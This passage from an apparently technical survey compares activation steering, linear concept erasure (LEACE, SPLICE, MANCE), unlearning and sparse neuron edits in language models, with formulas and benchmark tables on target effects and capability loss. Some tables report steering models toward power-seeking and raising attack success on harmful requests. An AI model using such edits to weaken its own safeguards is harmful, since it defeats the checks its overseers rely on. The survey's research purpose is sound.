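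Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), is more selective. It first runs the unsteered model on sample benchmark questions and collects the differences $\mathbf{k}_a - \mathbf{k}_b$ between the keys of focus tokens $a$ and tail tokens $b$. It then finds the few directions $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_p$, at right angles to one another, that account for 90% of the squared length of these differences, and removes them from the steering vector:

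$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} - \sum_{i=1}^{p} (\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{u}_i)\, \mathbf{u}_i.$$

SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the gap most. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, which may be why steering still works.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two columns are target effects, and the other four are accuracies in percent, averaged over the steering tasks. IFBench tests instruction following. CAST steers only on certain prompts.

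| Method | Power-seeking (1–4) | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

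SKOP kept more than 95% of query steering's scores on the target behaviours and reduced the average loss on the four benchmarks from 33 points to 4. Luo and colleagues report a five- to sevenfold reduction across their experiments.

CAA did far worse here than in Raj's study, falling to chance on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. This is probably because Luo and colleagues steered at every layer and chose the strength that maximised the target effect, whereas Raj steered at one layer and limited the damage. These settings may also exaggerate SKOP's advantage, although SKOP still preserved more ability when Luo and colleagues varied the strength.

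SKOP doesn't solve the problem for CAA. A shift in the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs together, so the formula above no longer describes the whole effect. SKOP also leaves some damage in long texts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with query steering and 88% with SKOP.

In the riskiest heads, the part of the vector that SKOP removed caused most of the damage, while the part it kept produced most of the steering effect. Both parts are dense, so the damage depended on direction rather than on the number of coordinates changed.

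### Steering fewer tokens

Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering only some tokens might allow a better trade-off. Eshraghi and colleagues tested this by steering each token with probability $p$. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. Steering towards fear or sadness needed more tokens, and kept over 75% of the effect at $p = 0.7$.

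When they steered Gemma-2-2B to reduce toxicity, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. All their steering methods included corrections, such as a penalty on repeated phrases, that may have hidden some of the damage. They didn't run a general capability benchmark.

The comparison also isn't matched, because Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength they had chosen for steering every token, which made steering half the tokens a smaller edit. If damage at each token grows with the square of the shift, as it roughly does for small edits, steering half the tokens halves the damage, while halving the strength at every token cuts it to a quarter. So skipping tokens is worthwhile only if it preserves more of the target effect than lowering the strength does. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength tended to rise as they steered fewer tokens, which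 offsets some of the reduction in damage.

### Steering only when a condition holds

An edit can also skip entire conversations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST to make a model refuse some requests without refusing everything. CAST compares the activations on the user's prompt with a vector that represents a condition, such as the request being harmful. It checks only once, and if the condition holds, it adds a separate steering vector at every token of the answer. The edit is therefore sparse in prompts but still dense in tokens and coordinates.

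When the condition is not met, the model runs unchanged, so the damage to general ability depends on how often the condition is met by mistake. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik's results in the table above show CAST losing an average of 21 points on the four benchmarks. This is about half as much as CAA loses, but CAST also has a much smaller effect on both target behaviours. To cause this loss, the condition must have been met on many ordinary science and mathematics questions, which should never have triggered the steering. Power-seeking is probably a harder case than harmful requests because it has no obvious type of prompt to detect.

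A gate can instead adjust the steering strength as the model writes. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) tested this on MMLU, ARC and Winogrande (a test of common sense) and averaged the results over two small Llama models. Accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with gated steering and 62.3% with CAA. When the models were steered toward two goals at once, accuracy was 63.9% with gated steering and 41.6% with CAA. These scores favour gating only if it changes the target behaviour as much as CAA does.

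## Removing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure is complete when no classifier can predict the concept from the activations, whereas steering has no natural stopping point. An engineer might use erasure to stop a model that sorts job applications from using gender. But gender correlates with information the model needs, such as the applicant's profession, so erasing gender can damage that information too.

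### What linear erasure requires

Most methods aim only to hide the concept from linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the coordinates. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines success as linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function.

They proved that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than the best constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, the classifier would then give every text the same output, so it can't do better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a classifier that gives a small weight to the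 difference has a lower cross-entropy loss than the constant guess.

Deleting the most predictive coordinates can fail to remove a concept, because the means are equal only if every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept. Suppose a model has 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and texts about men and texts about women differ on each by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation. A single coordinate predicts gender with only 52% accuracy, but the best linear classifier combines them all and reaches 99.9%. Deleting half the coordinates lowers its accuracy to 98.8%, and deleting all but 96 lowers it to 69%.

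### From repeated projection to a single edit

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, removes directions instead of coordinates. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the component of every activation vector along the classifier's weights, so that classifier can no longer predict the concept. It repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than guessing.

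INLP can take many rounds, because a classifier's weight vector usually isn't parallel to the difference between the class means, so some of the difference survives each projection. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early Google model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

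LEACE is an affine edit, $r(\mathbf{x}) = P\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$. If $\Sigma_{xz}$ holds the covariances between the coordinates and the concept's labels, the edit changes them to $P\Sigma_{xz}$, so linear erasure requires $P\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. This fixes the directions that $P$ must remove, but not where the edited vectors end up. Belrose and colleagues use that freedom to minimise the mean squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $r(\mathbf{x})$. The solution is

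$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{xz}} W (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}), \qquad W = \left(\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2}\right)^{+},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\Sigma_{xx}$ are the mean and covariance of the activations, $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ projects orthogonally onto the space spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$.

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has variance one. Uncorrelated quantities then lie at right angles, so an orthogonal projection can remove the part that correlates with the concept without changing anything uncorrelated with it. $W^{+}$ then undoes the whitening.

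For a concept with two values, whose class means differ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the formula reduces to

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1} \boldsymbol{\delta}}\; \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

if $\Sigma_{xx}$ is invertible. The edit measures the concept along $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and moves the vector along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. It therefore has rank one, although it usually changes every coordinate. With $k$ values the rank is at most $k - 1$, hence 17 for 18 tags.

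Of all affine edits that achieve linear erasure, LEACE changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance. This holds even if the distance weights some directions more than others, whatever the fixed weights are. An engineer therefore doesn't need the Fisher matrix to choose among affine erasers, even though equal changes in different directions affect a model's predictions unequally. But Fisher-weighted squared distance approximates the KL divergence only for small changes, and LEACE's change can be large.

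### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Half the texts are about women, and the class means differ by $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (2, 1)$. Then $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta} = (2/3, -1/3)$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta} = 1$, so LEACE is

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{3}\,(2, 1).$$

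The table compares it with other edits. The accuracies assume that each group is normally distributed and that both groups have the same covariance.

| Edit | The vector (3, 3) becomes | Difference in means | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | 72% | 0 |
| Delete the first coordinate | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 59% | 5 |
| Delete both coordinates | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 10 |
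| One round of INLP | (1.8, 3.6) | (0.8, 1.6) | 63% | 1.8 |
| Orthogonal projection along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ | (−0.6, 1.2) | (0, 0) | 50% | 8.2 |
| LEACE | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 50% | 5 |

Deleting the more predictive coordinate changes the activations as much as LEACE does, but leaves some information about gender. Orthogonal projection removes this information but changes the activations more. The two coordinates mostly rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to gender, and the projection removes much of this shared variation because the variation lies close to the direction of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. LEACE subtracts one coordinate from the other when it measures gender, which cancels most of the shared variation in the measurement.

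### Scrubbing parts of speech from every layer

After a concept is erased from one layer of a language model, later layers may recompute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fitted the edits in layer order, each on activations that the earlier edits had already changed, because edits fitted to the original model might not fully erase the concept once all of them are active. They write that applying INLP to every layer does so much combined damage that the model outputs gibberish.

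They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models. The table shows each model's loss on new text in bits per byte, a version of log perplexity. One extra bit means the model gives each byte, on average, half the probability it gave before. The random control removes a random subspace of the same rank, and SAL is an older method that uses orthogonal projection. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

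| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
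| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in every model, but it still left three of the four Pythia models predicting text worse than token frequencies alone would. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. This is plausible, but the random control is weak. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random dimensions out of 4,096 account for about 0.4% of the variance, and the part-of-speech directions probably account for more. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing grammatical information from the effect of making a larger edit.

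*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter control, a random erasure that removes as much energy as the real one. At layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation shrank the distances between minimal pairs (closely matched sentences that differ in negation) by about 10%, while the random erasure shrank them by 0.1%. Further tests found that the effects were specific to the erased concept in 8 of 11 cases.

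Removing a narrower concept can do much less damage. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

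### Protecting the task

These results are from 2023, and later methods try to fix two weaknesses of LEACE. It edits activations without regard to which information the model needs, and nonlinear classifiers can often still detect the concept afterward.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address the first weakness with SPLICE. The engineer supplies a second label $y$ for the information to protect, and SPLICE makes the smallest edit that satisfies

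$$P\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the protected label covaries with the activations along $(1, 1)$. SPLICE still removes $(2, 1)$, but every edited vector now lies on the line spanned by $(1, 1)$, so $(3, 3)$ does not change. But the mean squared change is 10, twice that of LEACE and the same as deleting both coordinates.

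Holstege and colleagues proved that all erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if an engineer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation after the edit. But the choice of eraser matters in a language model because the later layers stay fixed. They tested this on the last layer of three Llama models, using sentences about people in various professions. They estimated how strongly stereotypes ("plumber") and factual gender ("waitress") influenced each model's choice between "he" and "she". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" increase when a profession's score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

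| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept the most factual information. But SPLICE also raised the influence of factual information well above its original value in Llama 2 7B and lowered it in Llama 3 8B, so protecting the covariance doesn't exactly preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

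Protecting a task can conflict with erasing a concept that correlates with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that turn medical images into vectors. In its chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung is one point higher in patients with the condition, whether or not they have a tube. The average score would then be 0.77 points higher in images with a tube. Linear erasure of the tube concept makes the two averages equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77 points lower. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to predict whether there is a tube.

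He and colleagues proved that no edit, including SPLICE, can avoid this conflict if it keeps a linear signal for the task. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between tube and no-tube images that share a diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. But across all the images, the tube can still be predicted to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it.

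### Classifiers that are not linear

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how well nonlinear classifiers can recover an erased concept. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from a middle layer of each of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to predict the erased concept. Each concept had a control that the edit should preserve, such as profession for gender. With LEACE, accuracy on the control fell by no more than one percentage point in 38 of 39 cases. In those 38 cases, the network's accuracy on the erased concept was still, on average, about 18 points higher than always guessing the majority class.

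MANCE repeatedly trains a neural network to predict the concept from the activations, then uses the network's gradient to remove the signal it found. At each step, it finds the natural activations most similar to the one being edited and moves that activation a limited distance, only along directions in which the similar ones vary. The best version starts with LEACE and a related linear edit. With a limit of three points on the loss for a control concept, it reduced the remaining signal to 0.0 points on average and stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 cases. A version with steps of similar size but no restriction on direction left 9.8 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 cases. This supports the view that pushing activations outside their usual range causes damage. However, Avitan and colleagues used only one control concept per dataset. They also tested stored activations, so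 the results don't show how well the edited models would write.

In this study, linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, while gender was the hardest concept to remove because it correlates with profession. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lets the engineer choose the rank of the projection, which sets the trade-off between removing the concept and preserving other information. *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

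### When concepts overlap

Two concepts can also share directions inside the model. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved a limit on what a linear edit can then do. If the directions of features A and B have cosine $\rho$, an edit that removes B completely and leaves A unchanged must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

This is 1.7 when the cosine is 0.8 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. If the directions are parallel or opposite, no linear edit can do it.

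Another experiment used small networks trained to squeeze 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B in opposite directions. Using LEACE to erase B raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the output layer to stop outputting B left the error on A unchanged, but it hid B rather than removing it. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised from 50% to 82% the chance that an input with B scored higher than an input without it.

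In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same trade-off in image generators. They used 13 methods to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 forget dogs, bears, horses, cats or castles. They prompted the model with the target's name, its usual context ("a jockey at the racetrack"), and related concepts, such as a donkey. The table shows average percentages for some of the methods. SAeUron, which removes SAE features, was not tested on castles.

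| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears from context | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the 13 methods removed the target from more than 90% of the images that named it while preserving more than 80% of related concepts.

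Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the activations. They define the entanglement $\kappa$ as the fraction of the target's region of activation space that other concepts share. If an edit leaves at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of the target appearing for any prompt, they prove that it must move the activations for other concepts by an average of at least

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L},$$

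where $L$ limits how quickly the probability of a concept can change as activations move. The proof assumes that erasure has to move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance.

The estimated entanglement was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs, so for equally strong erasure the minimum damage is 3.3 times as large for dogs. STEREO moved the activations for related concepts 3.4 times as far when it erased dogs as when it erased castles. It preserved 32% of the images of related concepts when erasing castles, 15% when erasing horses and 2% when erasing dogs. In four methods tested on five more targets, damage also tended to rise with entanglement, but none of the individual correlations was strong enough to be statistically significant. The bound explains why some damage is unavoidable, but methods with similar levels of erasure differ greatly in how much damage they do,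 which suggests that many do more than necessary.

### Damage close to the target

Unlearning methods, which try to remove the effect of particular training examples, also do most of their damage nearby. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared image classifiers after unlearning with models retrained without the deleted examples, so that they didn't count changes that deletion itself would cause. In linear regression, they proved that unlearning one example $\mathbf{x}_f$ by reversing its training signal adds a loss on a retained example $\mathbf{x}_q$ that is approximately proportional to

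$$\langle \mathbf{x}_q, \mathbf{x}_f \rangle^2.$$

An example with an inner product of 0.8 has 64 times as much extra loss as one with 0.1. Deleting the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits reduced accuracy most for the digits whose representations were closest to that of the 9.

Further training on retained data only partly solves this. Dolgova and Stich showed in a simplified model that it can restore correct predictions on the retained training examples but not on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, report that damage in language models is also concentrated near the target, and they train more often on retained examples close to it. Evaluators should therefore test a model made to forget one author on questions about similar authors before trusting its average score.

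### Removing SAE features

Removing SAE features might seem a way to avoid such damage, because each feature is active on only some texts. The usual edit subtracts the contribution of a chosen set $S$ of latents from an activation $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \sum_{q \in S} z_q(\mathbf{h})\, \mathbf{d}_q,$$

where $z_q(\mathbf{h})$ is the value of latent $q$, $\mathbf{d}_q$ its direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Where none of the chosen latents is active, the edit does nothing.

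In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tested feature removal on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some fictional authors and remember others. Removing features from standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) harmed knowledge of the authors to be remembered almost as much as knowledge of those to be forgotten. The researchers suggest this happens because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and so favours patterns that account for much of the variation in the activations. In a Qwen model, the three strongest background patterns had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest patterns left in the target activations once the background was removed.

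SCALPEL adds a second goal to SAE training, which is that paraphrases of the facts about one author should activate similar latents, while texts about other authors should activate different ones. It then removes the latents that are much more active on the target than on background text. On Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, SCALPEL was substantially more selective than standard SAEs and competitive with two established methods that change the weights. Both kinds of SAE allow sparse edits, so the improvement probably came from features that fit the target better, not from changing fewer features.

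## Changing individual neurons and coordinates

Neurons and coordinates are already part of the model, so an engineer can edit them without first training a dictionary of features. The hard part is choosing which of several hundred thousand to change. A good choice strongly affects the target behaviour and barely affects anything else, but most selection methods measure only the effect on the target.

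### Ways to choose and change units

Comparing activations takes the least compute of any method for choosing units. The engineer runs the model on examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, then picks the units whose activations differ most between the two sets. But a neuron may respond to a behaviour, such as flattery, without helping to produce it. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so ranking units by the size of the difference favours late layers.

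Gradients are closer to a measure of cause. One backward pass gives the rate at which the target output changes with each unit's activation. To predict the effect of moving a unit from its usual value to its value when the behaviour occurs, the engineer multiplies this rate by the difference between the two values. The prediction is reliable only for small changes, and it treats each unit as if the others stayed the same.

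A learned mask accounts for units that act together. The engineer gives every unit a number between 0 and 1 that scales the edit to that unit, trains these numbers together, and penalises masks with many large entries. Each behaviour needs its own training run.

After choosing the units, the engineer can set their activations to zero, multiply them by a constant or add a fixed amount to them. Zeroing can only remove what a unit contributes. Multiplying can strengthen or weaken a unit but does nothing where it is inactive. Adding also works where the unit is inactive, which is useful when the model has to bring up something the text gives it no reason to mention.

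### Counting instead of measuring

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of growing activations by counting. Their method, AUSteer, uses pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For each coordinate $i$, it finds the share of the $N$ pairs in which the coordinate is higher for the correct answer:

$$r_i^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(x_i^{j,\mathrm{correct}} > x_i^{j,\mathrm{incorrect}}\right).$$

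In AUSteer, $r_i^{-}$ is the share of pairs in which coordinate $i$ is lower for the correct answer. The coordinate's score is either this share or the share of pairs in which it is higher, whichever is larger. A coordinate that is higher for the correct answer in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, however small the differences are. AUSteer ranks coordinates from all layers together and edits those with the highest scores, up to 100 in these experiments.

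The counting needs enough pairs to make perfect scores unlikely by chance. Llama 2 7B has 131,072 attention-head coordinates. If they all varied independently at random, about 256 would get a perfect score from ten pairs, but probably none would from 20.

AUSteer then multiplies each chosen coordinate by $1 + \alpha r_i^{+}$ if it is usually higher for correct answers, and by $1 - \alpha r_i^{-}$ if it is usually lower. This rule can push a negative coordinate in the wrong direction. If a coordinate is usually −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones, AUSteer multiplies it by more than one, which moves it from −1 towards −2. The problem can't be too serious in practice, because in Gemma 2 9B multiplying gave an average accuracy of 84.0%, while adding the mean difference gave 82.1%.

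The best-known result comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.52% correctly without an edit. An earlier method called SADI, which steered all 128 coordinates of one attention head in layer 27, raised this to 73.70%. Changing only coordinate 84 of that head raised it to 74.53%, and changing four helpful coordinates together raised it further. Adding two harmful coordinates to the edit lowered accuracy. Coordinate 84 was the best of the quarter of the head's coordinates that the researchers tried, so some of its 0.83-point lead over the whole head may be luck.

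The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over BoolQ and four other sets of common-sense and arithmetic questions.

| Model | No edit | CAA | SADI | AUSteer on attention heads | AUSteer on feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

AUSteer does best on average in all three models, but these are target effects, since the researchers measured each edit's accuracy on the task it was made for. If an edit for BoolQ made the model worse at arithmetic, the table wouldn't show it. The closest the main experiments come to checking for side effects is having three people rate fluency and variety from 1 to 5. AUSteer scored 0.1 to 0.2 points above SADI, which is little evidence for or against side effects.

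Choosing the right coordinates matters, though the counting rule may matter less. In Gemma 2 9B, editing random coordinates gave 79.1%, barely above the score with no edit, while choosing them by the size of the activation difference gave 83.1%.

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues had models work a given concept into their answers. AUSteer had about as little effect, and did about as little damage, as the shuffled-label control. On Gemma-2-2B-it, it improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean, a dense vector computed as a difference of means, raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Because AUSteer had so little effect, its low damage in this test is weak evidence that editing fewer coordinates is safer.

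The two sets of results are compatible. A BoolQ question already leads the model to compare "yes" with "no", and rescaling a few coordinates can change which one it outputs. When the model answers a question about tax, it probably activates little related to bridges, so AUSteer may have little to multiply.

### Searching for coordinates that work together

Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), the method of Ernst and colleagues, adds fixed amounts to attention-head coordinates and searches for a set of coordinates that work well together. To make a model name a country's capital without being told the task, they record activations on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The mean difference $\mathbf{a}'$ between the two sets of activations gives each coordinate a natural step size. They multiply it by a smoothed gradient to predict each coordinate's benefit, then start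 the search from the $n$ coordinates with the highest predicted benefit.

The search then adjusts a vector of strengths $\mathbf{s}$ to solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{s}} \; \mathrm{CE}\left(f_{\mathbf{s} \odot \mathbf{a}'}(x),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to at most } n \text{ nonzero entries in } \mathbf{s},$$

where $f_{\mathbf{s} \odot \mathbf{a}'}$ is the edited model and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer $y$. It recomputes the gradients with the current edit in place, so it can drop a coordinate that has become useless or harmful alongside the others. It runs for up to 50 steps and restarts from several slightly different starting points.

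Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six, the model picks the answer out of the prompt, such as the fruit in a list of words, and in the other six it has to supply the answer itself. They compared DSI with function vectors, which are dense vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with each function vector applied at its best layer. Function vectors don't fit Gemma 3's architecture.

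| Model | Answer in the prompt | No edit | Function vector | DSI, 64 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 28 | 63 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 2 | 57 | 89 |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 3 | 43 | 98 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 4 | 33 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 12 | – | 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | – | 86 |

In Qwen3 8B, 4 to 32 coordinates were often enough. Sets this small worked much better when the coordinates could come from any layer than when they all had to come from one. With 64 or more coordinates, a single layer was enough.

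These results show that a very small edit can switch on a task, but the comparison with function vectors is unfair. DSI uses gradients to optimise its edit for each task, whereas a function vector is an unoptimised average. Some of DSI's advantage probably comes from this optimisation and would remain if the edit were dense.

AxBench is a better test because it includes dense methods that use training. Its task is for Gemma 2 models to express a concept in open-ended answers, much as in SteerScope. With as many coordinates as the stream has, DSI scored about as well as recent dense methods. Cutting the set to 1,024 hardly changed the score. With 64, the score fell but still matched some dense baselines. Since 64 coordinates can work on this kind of task, AUSteer probably failed in SteerScope more because of how it changes coordinates than because of how few it changes.

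AxBench also provides the main check on side effects. Its score is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so an edit that produces nonsense can't score well. But it doesn't cover knowledge, mathematics or safety, so DSI's effect on general competence remains largely unknown.

### Learning which coordinates to leave out

A learned mask starts from the opposite end, with a dense steering vector, and removes the coordinates that contribute least. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, train a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a mask $\mathbf{m}$ together. Their method, CAS-BiPO, changes the residual stream after one layer to

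$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, (\mathbf{m} \odot \mathbf{v}).$$

Training raises the probability of answers that show the behaviour relative to answers that don't. Half the time, it flips the sign of the edit so that the reversed edit makes the behaviour less likely. A penalty on the mask grows when too few entries are near zero. After training, each entry of the mask becomes 0 or 1.

In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the masked vectors kept 97% to 100% of the effect of BiPO, the dense method they build on. On a scale from 1 to 4, judges rated answers for power-seeking at 2.86 to 2.87 with the masked vectors and 2.94 with the dense vector. For wealth-seeking, the scores were 3.96 and 3.98. Results on harmful requests were more mixed. At strength 1, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with the mask and 82% without it. At strength 2, the rates were about 2% and 0%.

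In the masks that Doan and colleagues measured, 55% to 71% of the entries were near zero, so these edits used 29% to 45% of the coordinates. Doan and colleagues describe the edits as using only 10% to 30%, but that was the target they set in training. The measured range is still a substantial reduction, though a mask with more than a thousand coordinates is not small.

They also argue that the mask identifies the coordinates that cause the behaviour. In one experiment, a mask covering 26.7% of the coordinates accounted for 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. This is weak evidence because the residual stream carries every addition forward, so the edited coordinates would have changed most even if the mask had been random. The random subset used for comparison accounted for 51.2% of the change, which is also odd, because a random 26.7% of the coordinates should account for about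 26.7% of any total.

The method selects residual stream coordinates, so a rotated copy of the model would need a different and perhaps much larger mask. Doan and colleagues expect sparse edits to preserve other abilities better, but they tested only the four target behaviours.

### Weighting every neuron

Wu and colleagues test general competence. Their method, CANS, changes nearly every feed-forward neuron, each in proportion to the ratio of its estimated benefit to its estimated damage. They compare it with CAA and with methods that choose neurons only by their link to the target.

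Two of these methods come from earlier work. AurA measures how well each feed-forward coordinate separates undesired responses from desired ones, on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It multiplies every coordinate that scores above 0.5 by

$$2\,(1 - \mathrm{AUROC}),$$

so a score of 0.75 halves the coordinate and a score of 1 removes it. H-Neurons trains a classifier to recognise hallucinations from each neuron's contribution, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. It then weakens the neurons that keep a positive weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, it chose 68 neurons.

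The third method, a control, uses the same gradients as CANS but picks the top 8,000 neurons, or 1,000 for hallucination, and scales them all by the same factor.

The first number in each cell of the table is the rate of the undesired behaviour, so lower is better. Depending on the behaviour, it is the share of harmful requests that succeed, the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, or the share of false answers on TruthfulQA. The second number is capability, measured as the average score on IFEval, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning test). All figures are percentages.

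| Model and target | No edit | CAA | AurA | H-Neurons | Top neurons by gradient | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
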